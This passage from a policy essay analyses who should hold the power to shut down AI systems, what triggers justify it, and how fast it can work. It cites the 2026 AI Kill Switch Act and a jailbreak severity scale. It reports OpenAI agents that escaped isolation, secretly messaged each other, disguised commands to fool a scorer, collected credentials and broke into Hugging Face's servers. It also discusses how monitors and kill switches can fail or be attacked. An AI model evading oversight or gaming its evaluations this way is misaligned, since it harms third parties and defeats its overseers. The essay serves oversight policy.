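The order had no end date and would last until BIS replaced it. The members of Congress asked what criteria would justify lifting it, on what timetable, and who in the administration would decide. Lutnick made the decision after private talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that when he allowed Mythos 5 back for selected users, it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick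 reserved the right in his final letter to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

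## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and who can overrule them?

In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary could restrict two Anthropic models, decide how long the restrictions lasted and choose when to lift them. Sharing those decisions would make the power harder to abuse, but it could also delay an urgent shutdown. Ryoji Morii, who runs the company Insynergy, says in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that a shutdown power invites political or commercial abuse if it is too concentrated and is useless when needed if it is spread too widely.

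Ideally, whoever holds the power to order a shutdown would know enough to decide well, act quickly and have little to gain from a bad decision. Every candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria. The speeds below are rough estimates, because few of these bodies have had to stop an AI system.

| Who decides | What they know | How fast they can act | What they lose by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
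| Developer | The model and its test results | Minutes to hours | Revenue, and ground to competitors |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Which machines are running, but often not what for | Minutes, once it knows which machines to stop | Fees from a large customer |
| Deployer | How the model behaves in its own work | At once, for its own use | Its own service |
| Minister | What agencies and companies report | Hours | Little money, but perhaps political support |
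| Independent regulator | What it can test, or make companies hand over | Hours, if it keeps staff on call | Little |
| Court | What the parties put before it | Hours for an emergency order, months for a full ruling | Nothing directly |
| Several parties jointly | Potentially more than any one of them | As fast as the slowest | Depends on the members |
| International body | What governments and companies share | Probably days or longer | The goodwill of member states |

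### Leaving the decision to companies

A developer knows its model best and can usually stop it without help. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial". But Vermeer doubts that companies would use one, because a shutdown would hurt their competitive position and disrupt their operations. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks a switch is useless unless the company has decided in advance how it will respond when something goes wrong. A written threshold for shutdown might also make it harder for managers to justify keeping a profitable model running.

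Developers don't always know what their systems are doing. Hugging Face detected and stopped July's intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), uses that delay to argue for the AI Kill Switch Act. The delay is a good reason not to rely on the developer alone, but an official with the power to order a shutdown would have known no more than OpenAI did unless Hugging Face had alerted the official.

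A cloud or data-centre operator can stop an agent when the developer refuses or can't be reached. But it usually can't see what its customers' models are doing, so it depends on somebody else's warning. It may also have interests of its own. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and sells competing models.

Deployers such as banks, hospitals and airlines often see AI failures before the model's developer does, Perez points out, and they know what would happen to their customers if the model were shut down. But they can stop only their own use of the model, and they can't inspect it. An airline that distrusts an aircraft can draw on its own engineers, flight data and independent accident investigators, while a bank that distrusts an AI model has to rely mostly on what the developer tells it.

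### Giving it to a public authority

A minister can act within hours, use secret intelligence and answer to the legislature afterwards. The main objection is that ministers have political allies and enemies. They also tend to know little about a model beyond what others tell them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other senior officials, but not to get their agreement.

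An independent regulator would probably have the fewest conflicts of interest. Mike Litvinenko, who heads the company Eximion, told TechRound that developers need their own emergency stop, but that formal authority should belong to a public body with technical capacity, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Such a body would be hard to staff. Perez notes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, and meanwhile rely on what developers tell them. The EU's AI Act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but they can't compel access to the model or require anyone to act.

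Courts are better suited to reviewing an urgent shutdown than to ordering one. They hear both sides, give reasons and have no commercial stake in the system, but they act only when somebody brings a case. Perez finds that courts, like agencies, are much weaker against catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for anyone to assemble a record.

A government also has to decide which official is in charge. Perez points out that Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. The Commerce Secretary, who was not one of the five, issued the order against Anthropic after a warning went to the Treasury Secretary, who was one of them.

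### Acting jointly, or internationally

Requiring two officials to agree reduces mistaken shutdowns but misses more real emergencies. If each official recognises 90% of real emergencies and wrongly approves a shutdown in 10% of false alarms, and they judge independently, requiring both to agree cuts mistaken shutdowns from 10% to 1% of false alarms but raises missed emergencies from 10% to 19%.

| Rule | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that cause a shutdown |
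|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either may act alone | 99% | 19% |

The second signature is worth less than the table suggests if both officials read the same report from the developer, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

A different weakness of joint action among companies is that members can leave. Antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names came together in response to the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

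An international body could order the shutdown of copies of a model in several countries, and no single government could use that power against a rival. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, an executive at the online retailer EZContacts, told TechRound that the power should belong to a purpose-built international authority, since developers, individual governments and industry groups all have interests at stake. No such authority exists. Demetrius Floudas, an AI lawyer at the University of Cambridge, pointed to the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body whose ministers gave a mandate in February 2026 to start work on a binding treaty on AI risks. That work is still at the planning stage, so even a modest version of the international "Off Switch" that MIRI researchers propose is a long way off.

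A sensible arrangement would divide the power according to how much a shutdown affects and how long it lasts. Each company could stop its own part of a system on its own judgement. A minister or regulator could order a wider stop for a few days. Keeping a widely used model off for weeks would need the agreement of a second body, which by then would have had time to look at the evidence.

### Favouritism and pressure

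An order against a single company is easy to misuse, because its rivals can go on selling similar models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the June order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". The suspicion does damage even if the officials acted honestly, since the next company to receive an order may assume it was singled out unfairly and fight the order. Requiring officials to explain why they are leaving comparable models running would help, and would take fairly little effort.

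Officials can also use a shutdown power without issuing an order. Later that June, Perez reports, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The request rested on voluntary agreements. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose two models may find such a request hard to refuse, and it has no order to challenge in court.

Foreign governments have a similar worry. Some American allies were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the order came, according to Just Security. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

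Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The policy framework Anthropic published under the same title would let the government "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

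Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. After the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in fair procedure once it became a target, but it had warned against excessive power before then.

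Amodei's proposal fits best before a release, when testers have time and no customer depends on the model. Stopping a model already in use needs a faster procedure, and therefore stronger checks afterwards.

### A switch worth attacking

Unauthorised people might also gain control of a kill switch. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls a mandated switch a backdoor, a deliberately built weakness that attackers will try to exploit. Its example is an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Within a year, according to the article, researchers had found a flaw that let unauthorised parties exploit that access. The Washington Examiner opinion piece also says a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and recommends rigorous testing, secure design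 and resilience instead.

The Clipper chip is only a loose parallel for an AI kill switch. The flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access to it, so the closer parallel would be a kill switch that fails when officials need it. CyberScoop's article also acknowledges that the chip put secrets at risk, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

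Developers who host their own models can already turn them off. The bill before the U.S. Congress would require them to keep that ability, but the government couldn't shut down a model directly, because the Secretary would have to order the company to do it. The bill therefore wouldn't give intruders an entirely new way in, but it could make an existing one more dangerous, since a single, well-tested control that stops everything at once is more useful to an intruder than a collection of manual procedures.

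The risk is greater for chips that need a periodically renewed licence to run. One 2024 proposal for such chips, summarised by Slashdot, came with a warning that criminals might target the mechanism. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stricter version to Hall, in which a chip stops unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute. An attacker could stop these chips by blocking the messages, without forging any, and a brief fault at the authority could halt every data centre that depended on it. Week-long licences would keep the chips running through such a fault, but a shutdown could then take up to a week.

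There are three main replies to the security objection:

- **Separated keys.** If each system has its own key, a thief who steals one can't stop the rest. Perez adds that any stop command should be checked twice, to confirm who sent it and whether that person may order this particular action. The checks should run where the agent can't interfere with them.
- **Joint approval.** An intruder would have to compromise two people or organisations instead of one. Slashdot's summary includes a proposal to make several parties approve risky AI training, and the same rule could apply to very broad shutdowns. As with the two officials, it would also cause more delays and missed emergencies.
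- **Limited scope.** Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a switch can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A key that can suspend only a single account is hardly worth stealing.

CyberScoop's article also raises the concern that foreign governments might not run American agents if their makers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. That concern is real, but the June order cut off foreign users even though no such law existed. Clear limits on the shutdown power might reassure foreign governments more than having no statute.

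### A military exception

On 5 June, a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed a directive meant to keep a different set of AI systems running: those the armed forces depend on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade these systems, and that no one materially modifies them without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this through contracts or other means. As far as the law allows, they must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

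This makes sense because a commander can't rely on a system that its supplier might withdraw during a battle. The memorandum doesn't rule out off switches, but the government would hold them instead of the vendor. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the developer may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and would then have to persuade its customer to stop using the system.

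Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Just Security that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the constraints that contractors may build into it. Just Security's essay adds that the June order made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States. The two policies are consistent in that both give Washington the final decision. But the memorandum guards only against companies and adversaries, not against an order from another department. Federal agencies were among the organisations that had to wait until 26 June for permission to use Mythos 5 again.

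The memorandum would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to cut off users and has no exemption for military users. A vendor that hosted a model for the armed forces probably could not comply with both. If Congress passed the bill, it would override the memorandum. The armed forces could avoid the conflict by running their own copies on government servers, as the memorandum allows in some cases. A developer ordered to shut down its service might then be unable to stop those copies.

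### Forty-eight hours to object

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary hasn't answered after five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

This procedure makes sense when the danger is real. If a petition suspended the order, a company could keep a harmful system running for a week just by filing one. The rule on silence also helps the company somewhat, because an official can't delay its case by not replying.

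The procedure in the bill before the U.S. Congress works much less well when the order is a mistake. The official who issued the order also answers the company's petition. The bill's text doesn't require the order to give reasons, so the company might have to write its objection in two days without knowing the evidence. If it uses the full 48 hours, it can wait seven days for an answer. A company at the bill's revenue floor would lose nearly $10 million in that time if its whole service were off. Winning in court later wouldn't bring back customers who had moved to a competitor.

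The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, and the bill doesn't remove that power. But judges may hesitate to suspend an emergency order when the government says lives are at stake and much of the evidence is secret.

Had this timetable applied to the June order, the Secretary could have waited until 19 June to answer Anthropic. Unless Anthropic had gone to court sooner, a court would have had eleven days to learn the facts and rule before the restrictions ended on 30 June.

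Perez thinks the bill comes closer than any other American proposal to the prompt review that an emergency power needs. Perez would also make each order expire unless renewed, so the government would have to justify continuing a shutdown, whereas the bill leaves the company to persuade somebody to end it. For a service whose value lies in being available, this is probably better protection than a faster appeal, and it still lets the government act at once.

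Only the company that receives the order can use the bill's appeal route, and its interests can differ from its customers'. A developer hoping for government contracts might accept a shutdown without appealing, while a hospital that relied on the model would want to contest it. In June a customer, Legion LegalTech, brought its own case against the Commerce Department's order. The bill doesn't address whether customers could still bring such cases. It could let organizations that use the model to provide essential services give evidence when the Secretary reconsiders an order, or at least require the Secretary to consider their dependence on the model.

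People harmed by a system that is still running have even less say. The bill gives them no way to demand a shutdown or to challenge the Secretary's refusal to order one. In the EU they can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but Perez notes that the authority need only take the complaint into account. Perez proposes a stronger right for deployers: if a deployer produced credible evidence that a system should be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

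### Several places to stop

All these arrangements work only if the person giving the order can reach the right switch. Perez argues that AI agents usually have no single right switch, because the model and the agent's program can each keep running when the other stops. The firms that control them may also be in different countries.

The July break-in had a stopping point that Perez's original list of six didn't include. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Halting one agent would have left the rest running, but cutting the shared channel might have disrupted the whole group. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without controlling any part of OpenAI's system.

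Perez would therefore require companies to maintain a switch at every stopping point they control and to use it when ordered. In an emergency, the public agency that oversees the system could give orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. Before a system went into service, a common plan would bind all the companies needed to shut it down.

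Writing that plan could be difficult, because a deployer may connect an agent to new tools every week. As a starting point, the EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. Those agreements don't have to cover what the companies owe each other in a shutdown, but legislators could extend them.

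Perez acknowledges that more stopping points also mean more controls to protect and more opportunities to impersonate someone with authority. If every company could halt the whole system on its own judgement, there would be more mistaken shutdowns, as there are when either of two officials may act alone. Perez's design reduces this problem by separating the ability to stop a system from the right to order a shutdown. A dozen companies could each maintain a switch for their own part, while only one agency could order them all to use their switches.

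## What evidence should justify a shutdown?

A shutdown power needs a trigger. The four main kinds are harm the system has caused, behaviour someone has observed, dangerous abilities measured in tests, and the failure of a safeguard.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Ten deaths | Damage that is hard to dispute | Danger that hasn't yet caused damage; small harms that add up |
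| Observed behaviour | An agent hides its actions from a monitor | A system slipping out of control before it does serious damage | Misuse by people whose instructions the system follows; anything nobody is watching |
| Measured capability | A model does very well on a hacking test | Danger that exists before release | Weaker systems with too much access; abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
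| Failed safeguard | A jailbreak | Misuse that has become possible but hasn't happened | Models that never had the safeguard; bypasses nobody has reported |

Harm is the easiest trigger to defend in court, because officials can point to the damage. But waiting for harm delays the shutdown, and Perez finds that existing institutions are bad at interrupting small harms before they add up. A lending model that wrongly rejects a few hundred people a week might never reach a threshold measured in deaths or millions of dollars.

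Behaviour can give an earlier warning, but only sufficiently serious behaviour should trigger a shutdown. Perez cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat, so a rule against any dishonesty would cover all of them. California and New York avoid this problem in their reporting laws, which count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

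Evidence of dangerous capabilities can justify a shutdown before anybody has misused a model. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Capability is a weaker reason to withdraw a model already in use, because the danger also depends on who can use those capabilities. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but the public version had much stronger safeguards.

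The June order against those two models came after a safeguard failed. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If finding one jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, a government could shut down every model on the market, so a safeguard failure is a useful trigger only with some measure of how severe the jailbreak is.

### The trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act

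The bill before the U.S. Congress requires the Secretary to find that a specified harm (ten deaths or $100 million of damage) or behaviour (sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or loss of control) "has occurred".

Perez objects that the bill reacts to a completed incident rather than to imminent harm. The objection is strong against the harm threshold, because if a system had killed nine people and was still running, the death toll would not yet justify an order, however likely a tenth death was. It is weaker against the behavioural triggers, since a system that disables its monitor meets the test even if it has hurt nobody.

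The behavioural triggers have the opposite problem because they have no minimum severity. The bill defines loss of control as pursuing any goal the developer or operator didn't intend. It gives serious examples, such as disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, but doesn't limit the definition to them. Read literally, the definition could cover a chatbot that keeps bringing up politics in unrelated answers. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a fault like that shouldn't lead to a full shutdown, but it would let the Secretary start giving orders.

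Dangerous abilities and failed safeguards don't count as triggers under the bill. A jailbreak like the one in June fits none of the four definitions well, so the Secretary would probably have to wait until somebody had used it to do enough damage. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu nevertheless says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, along with future cases of "insufficient guardrails".

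One remedy would be to let the Secretary order limited, temporary measures on evidence of a "credible risk", a phrase the bill already uses in its rules on what companies must be able to do. Perez proposes a somewhat stricter standard, that emergency orders be necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July break-in is a good test of the bill's trigger because it involved alarming behaviour but no reported deaths. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company began training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. They discovered they could use the store to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

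One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't grasp its significance. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The company then resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test that led to the break-in asked agents to exploit flaws in software. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

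The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers.

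Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and a day later the company linked its own agents to the attack.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The evidence for stopping the agents therefore existed in time, but a better legal trigger wouldn't have helped unless the law also required someone to look for that evidence.

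### Was it still a test?

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. OpenAI had set the tasks and launched the agents, which broke in while the test was still running. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers might test less if every failure they provoked could lead to a shutdown order.

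The other reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. On this view, the test ended, at least legally, when the agents left the environment built for it. The sponsors evidently think the bill would help in such a case, since they cite the incident in their announcement. However, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the bill was introduced before the breach.

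The second reading makes more sense as policy, but a company could easily use the text to argue against it. The controlled-environment condition applies only to red-teaming, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could resolve this by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment.

The exclusion might not apply to the earlier events, because in May and June the agents were in training, which isn't obviously "structured testing". Oddly, the bill might then cover agents passing notes inside OpenAI but exclude the attack on another company.

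Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would have to show that one of the four definitions applied. Loss of control fits best, but whether it applies depends on the goal OpenAI intended. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, said the models were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI could argue that the agents pursued the goal it had set, a passing score, by forbidden means. But by OpenAI's own account, some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which weakens that argument.

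Concealment is another possibility. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent successfully disguised a command it was running. The trials were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a human. The bill doesn't specify whether a test scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism.

A shutdown trigger based on what an AI system was trying to do will invite disputes. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, rejects the claim that the AI went rogue and warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. It is easier to prove that an agent entered another company's system without permission than to prove what its goal was. OpenAI has proposed a similar test based on conduct for California's reporting law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants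 California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its definition would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

The FRONTIER Act also defines critical safety incidents broadly, though for reporting rather than shutdowns. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act counts loss of control of a model as such an incident, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. Under the post's interpretation, any escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours.

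Under either reading, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because Hugging Face had already stopped it when OpenAI discovered its own part. An order on 20 July could only have guarded against a repeat, and by then OpenAI had begun to stop the tests itself.

### How likely must the harm be?

An incident that has already happened matters to a shutdown decision mainly as evidence of what the system will do next. The decision itself depends on how likely further harm is, how bad it would be, and what a shutdown would cost. A simple rule is to stop the system if

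probability of harm × size of the harm averted > daily cost of the shutdown × number of days

Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day and lasts long enough to remove a danger that would otherwise cause $2 billion in harm. Both figures are invented.

| Length of shutdown | Cost | Probability of harm above which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 million | 2.5% |
| 7 days | $350 million | 17.5% |
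| 19 days | $950 million | 47.5% |
| 40 days | $2 billion | No probability is high enough |

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June. An official who expected a shutdown to last one day could act on a fairly weak suspicion of harm, but one who expected it to last 19 days would need the probability of harm to be nearly 50%.

When the restart date is undefined, the official has to guess how long a shutdown will last. If it is equally likely to last one day or 19, its expected length is ten days and the threshold is 25%. Vague restart conditions therefore raise the amount of evidence needed to stop a system, and a careful official may hesitate to order even a brief stop if nobody can promise a quick restart.

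A firm date for looking at the evidence again has the opposite effect. Suppose that one day of testing would reveal for certain whether the danger was real, and that fixing a real problem would take another 18 days. The first day costs $50 million whatever the result, and the other 18 cost $900 million but are needed only if the alarm was right. If p is the probability that it was right, stopping to test is worthwhile when

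50 + 900p < 2,000p

which is true when p is above about 4.5%. The same danger that needed a 47.5% probability to justify an automatic 19-day shutdown needs less than a tenth of that to justify a day's pause for testing. Real tests are less reliable, so the true advantage would be smaller.

The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Irreversible harm.** A dollar figure is a poor measure of deaths, or of stolen weights that nobody can get back. Very large harms also change the result: if the potential damage were $100 billion, a 19-day stop would be worthwhile above a probability of about 1%.
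- **Partial measures.** Suppose that disabling one capability costs $5 million a day and averts 80% of the $2 billion harm. Over 19 days, this is worthwhile above about 6%. A full shutdown would cost another $855 million to avert at most another $400 million, so it would never be the better choice over that period. Officials should compare a shutdown with the next best measure and not just with doing nothing.
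- **Harm caused by stopping.** The cost of a shutdown isn't only lost revenue. If it also did $30 million a day of harm to hospital patients and other bystanders, the threshold for 19 days would rise from 47.5% to 76%.

The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of an unprecedented accident from a 5% chance, so writing a percentage into law would be a mistake. The calculation still helps show that a shutdown should need less proof if it is short, narrow or does little harm than if it is long and general.

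OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its own research that fits this pattern. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. This is reasonable for an internal test, because pausing it inconveniences few people outside the company. If the same rule applied to a service with millions of users, anyone who could trigger a convincing false alarm could cut them all off.

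### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify government action. When the controls ended, Anthropic said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak. In July it published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it still called an early draft.

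| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

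The four scores together give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, there is no quick fix or a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software.

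Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for deciding whether to shut down one model, because stopping it averts little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the scale could fail to capture a danger that grows across the whole industry. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others already offer, even though attackers are much better off than before.

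A rating also depends on what the assessors test. Anthropic says weaker models could match Amazon's demonstration. If so, the demonstration alone would probably rate CJS-0, but a test on harder flaws, like the one Zvi Mowshowitz proposed, might produce a higher rating.

The scale doesn't set a level that would justify a shutdown. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which isn't the same as withdrawing the model. A legislature could attach consequences to each level, but it would need somebody else to do the scoring, because the companies drafting the scale (Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google) all sell AI models or access to them. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so it would not have helped to judge agents that escaped from a test.

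### Who has the evidence, and who can get it?

The developer owns most of the evidence, including test results, activity logs and the model's written reasoning, and often decides what it means. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger", in which the law sets a threshold but lets the regulated company decide whether it has crossed it.

Outsiders learned a good deal about the July incident, but largely on OpenAI's terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment. Their investigation concentrated on about a week in July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important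 to their conclusions, except where they noted it, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent. It was much better than having only the company's word, but a regulator couldn't count on the same access from a developer that was fighting a shutdown.

It also couldn't count on hearing about the incident. According to The Next Web, the break-in didn't trigger California's disclosure law, and OpenAI revealed it by choice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements. According to Perez, they also warn that reports may end up in state agencies with little authority or expertise to act on them.

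The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger on gathering evidence than on shutdown triggers. The Secretary could subpoena testimony and documents and carry out investigations, including abroad where the law allows. The bill doesn't require an incident first, so officials could use these powers to follow up a suspicion. But it doesn't mention a right to test the model, and officials would need some reason to investigate.

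Employees are one source of evidence for a shutdown. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

Evidence could also come from independent evaluators inside AI companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies host such evaluators and give them the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea. The arrangement would rest on contracts, however, and Perez wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models, challenge a company's findings and get an answer from the regulator. Perez would also give deployers the provider's testing records and have them report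 serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time. The EU's AI Act currently requires deployers to tell the provider first.

Access won't be enough if the AI system can tamper with the evidence. Anthropic's own safety policy, which Perez quotes, warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to obscure evidence. The policy responds by holding such analyses to very high standards of evidence. Perez considers that a poor response, since a system that can falsify the evidence might also meet the standard. The disguised commands in July were a small example of the problem. Investigators could recognise them partly because the agents had written openly about wanting to deceive the scorer. A more careful system might leave no such admission, so a regulator would also need logs recorded somewhere the system can't reach.

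## How fast must a shutdown work, and in what order should it happen?

A shutdown has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible. That might leave seconds for an agent that trades shares, or weeks for a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly. Operating the switch takes only part of that time. Somebody also has to notice the problem, find out which system is causing it, decide to stop that system, get the order to whoever controls it, carry out the order and confirm that the system has stopped.

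### Six sources of delay

Documented times for these steps come from different incidents, some of them outside AI.

| Step | Documented time | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 89 minutes of unread warnings at the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012, before the damage began | Alarms that somebody has to answer |
| Establishing the source | Four days from Hugging Face's disclosure of the July break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its own role | Records that tie each action to a system |
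| Deciding | One to three days for aviation authorities to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 | Authority and triggers agreed in advance |
| Transmitting the order | No measured time; one estimate is hours, days or longer between companies | A named contact and a secure channel |
| Carrying it out | Under five hours for Anthropic's models in June 2026 | A technical switch |
| Confirming it | No measured time for an AI system | Checks that don't rely on the stopped system |

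A technical switch mainly shortens the time it takes to carry out a shutdown, but deciding to order one may take longer. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash. The European regulator followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, according to Perez. The regulators differed in how long they took to decide. The American order took effect immediately, except that aircraft already in the air could land, so a faster way of carrying it out would have saved almost no time.

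Deciding in advance who may stop a system, and when, is the only reliable way to shorten that step. European trading venues already have this kind of authority. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lists circumstances in which a venue can cancel a member's unexecuted orders, such as when erroneous duplicates appear in its order book, so the venue's staff don't have to debate whether they are allowed to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts in its own tests works similarly.

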